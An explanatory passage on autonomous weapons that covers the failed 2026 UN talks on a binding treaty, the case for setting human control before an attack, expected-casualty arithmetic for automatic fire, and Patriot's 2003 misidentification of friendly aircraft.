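International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The states asked an expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

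The Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a large majority in favour, though Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The majority could not overrule the objectors because decisions required consensus.

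### Control before the attack

Many military officers and engineers think that requiring approval for each shot would kill the people the rule is meant to protect. A missile skimming the sea at 700 metres per second that comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 40 seconds. If the ship can fire twice and each shot has a 0.75 chance of success, one missile in 16 gets through. If waiting for approval leaves time for only one shot, one in four gets through. Against 20 such missiles, the average number of hits would rise from 1.25 to 5. Two missiles killed 37 sailors on *Stark* in 1987, so at that rate the extra hits would kill about 70 people. *Stark*'s own Phalanx was on standby, though it might not have stopped the missiles even if it had been active.

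Hawley, one of the sharpest critics of how the Army ran Patriot, agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly. Bode and Watts's third condition, if applied literally to each shot, would rule out automatic fire from a gun that responds in six seconds, because nobody can question a target in that time.

On this view, people should exercise control before the operator has to decide. A commander can set where the weapon may fire, for how long and at what kind of target, and can keep friendly aircraft out of the area. The commander may have hours to do this, with maps and flight schedules, and so can think more carefully than an operator with six seconds. The Red Cross has recommended limits of this kind for autonomous weapons that do not target people. Bode and Watts accept that such limits help, but maintain that what happens at the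 console is decisive.

The risk of automatic fire depends heavily on how long the mode stays on. Suppose it would wrongly fire on one passing airliner in 10,000, and each airliner carries 150 people. If two airliners pass during a missile attack, the expected loss is 0.03 deaths, compared with the 70 in the example above. If the crew leaves the mode on for a month while 5,000 airliners pass, the expected loss is 75 deaths, and there may be no missile to stop. The case for automatic fire is therefore very strong during an attack and poor during a long watch over busy skies, such as Patriot's in 2003.

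Limits set in advance can also fail. A limit on target type works only if the machine can identify the type. In 2003 the Army had not assigned Patriot to shoot at aircraft, but it shot down friendly aircraft that it had misclassified as missiles. Iron Dome is safer in this respect because a rocket's path is distinctive. Limits on place and time do not depend on the machine's labels, but somebody has to know which aircraft will be there.

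The decision to switch on automatic fire can depend on the machine too. Bode and Watts explain that Patriot could fire without further human action once its crew had set it to "ready" in response to a reported threat. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 directive, gives such an account of the loss of the Navy jet. Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the battery fired. The officer had sensibly kept the weapon on standby until there was a threat, but Patriot's report was the only evidence of one.
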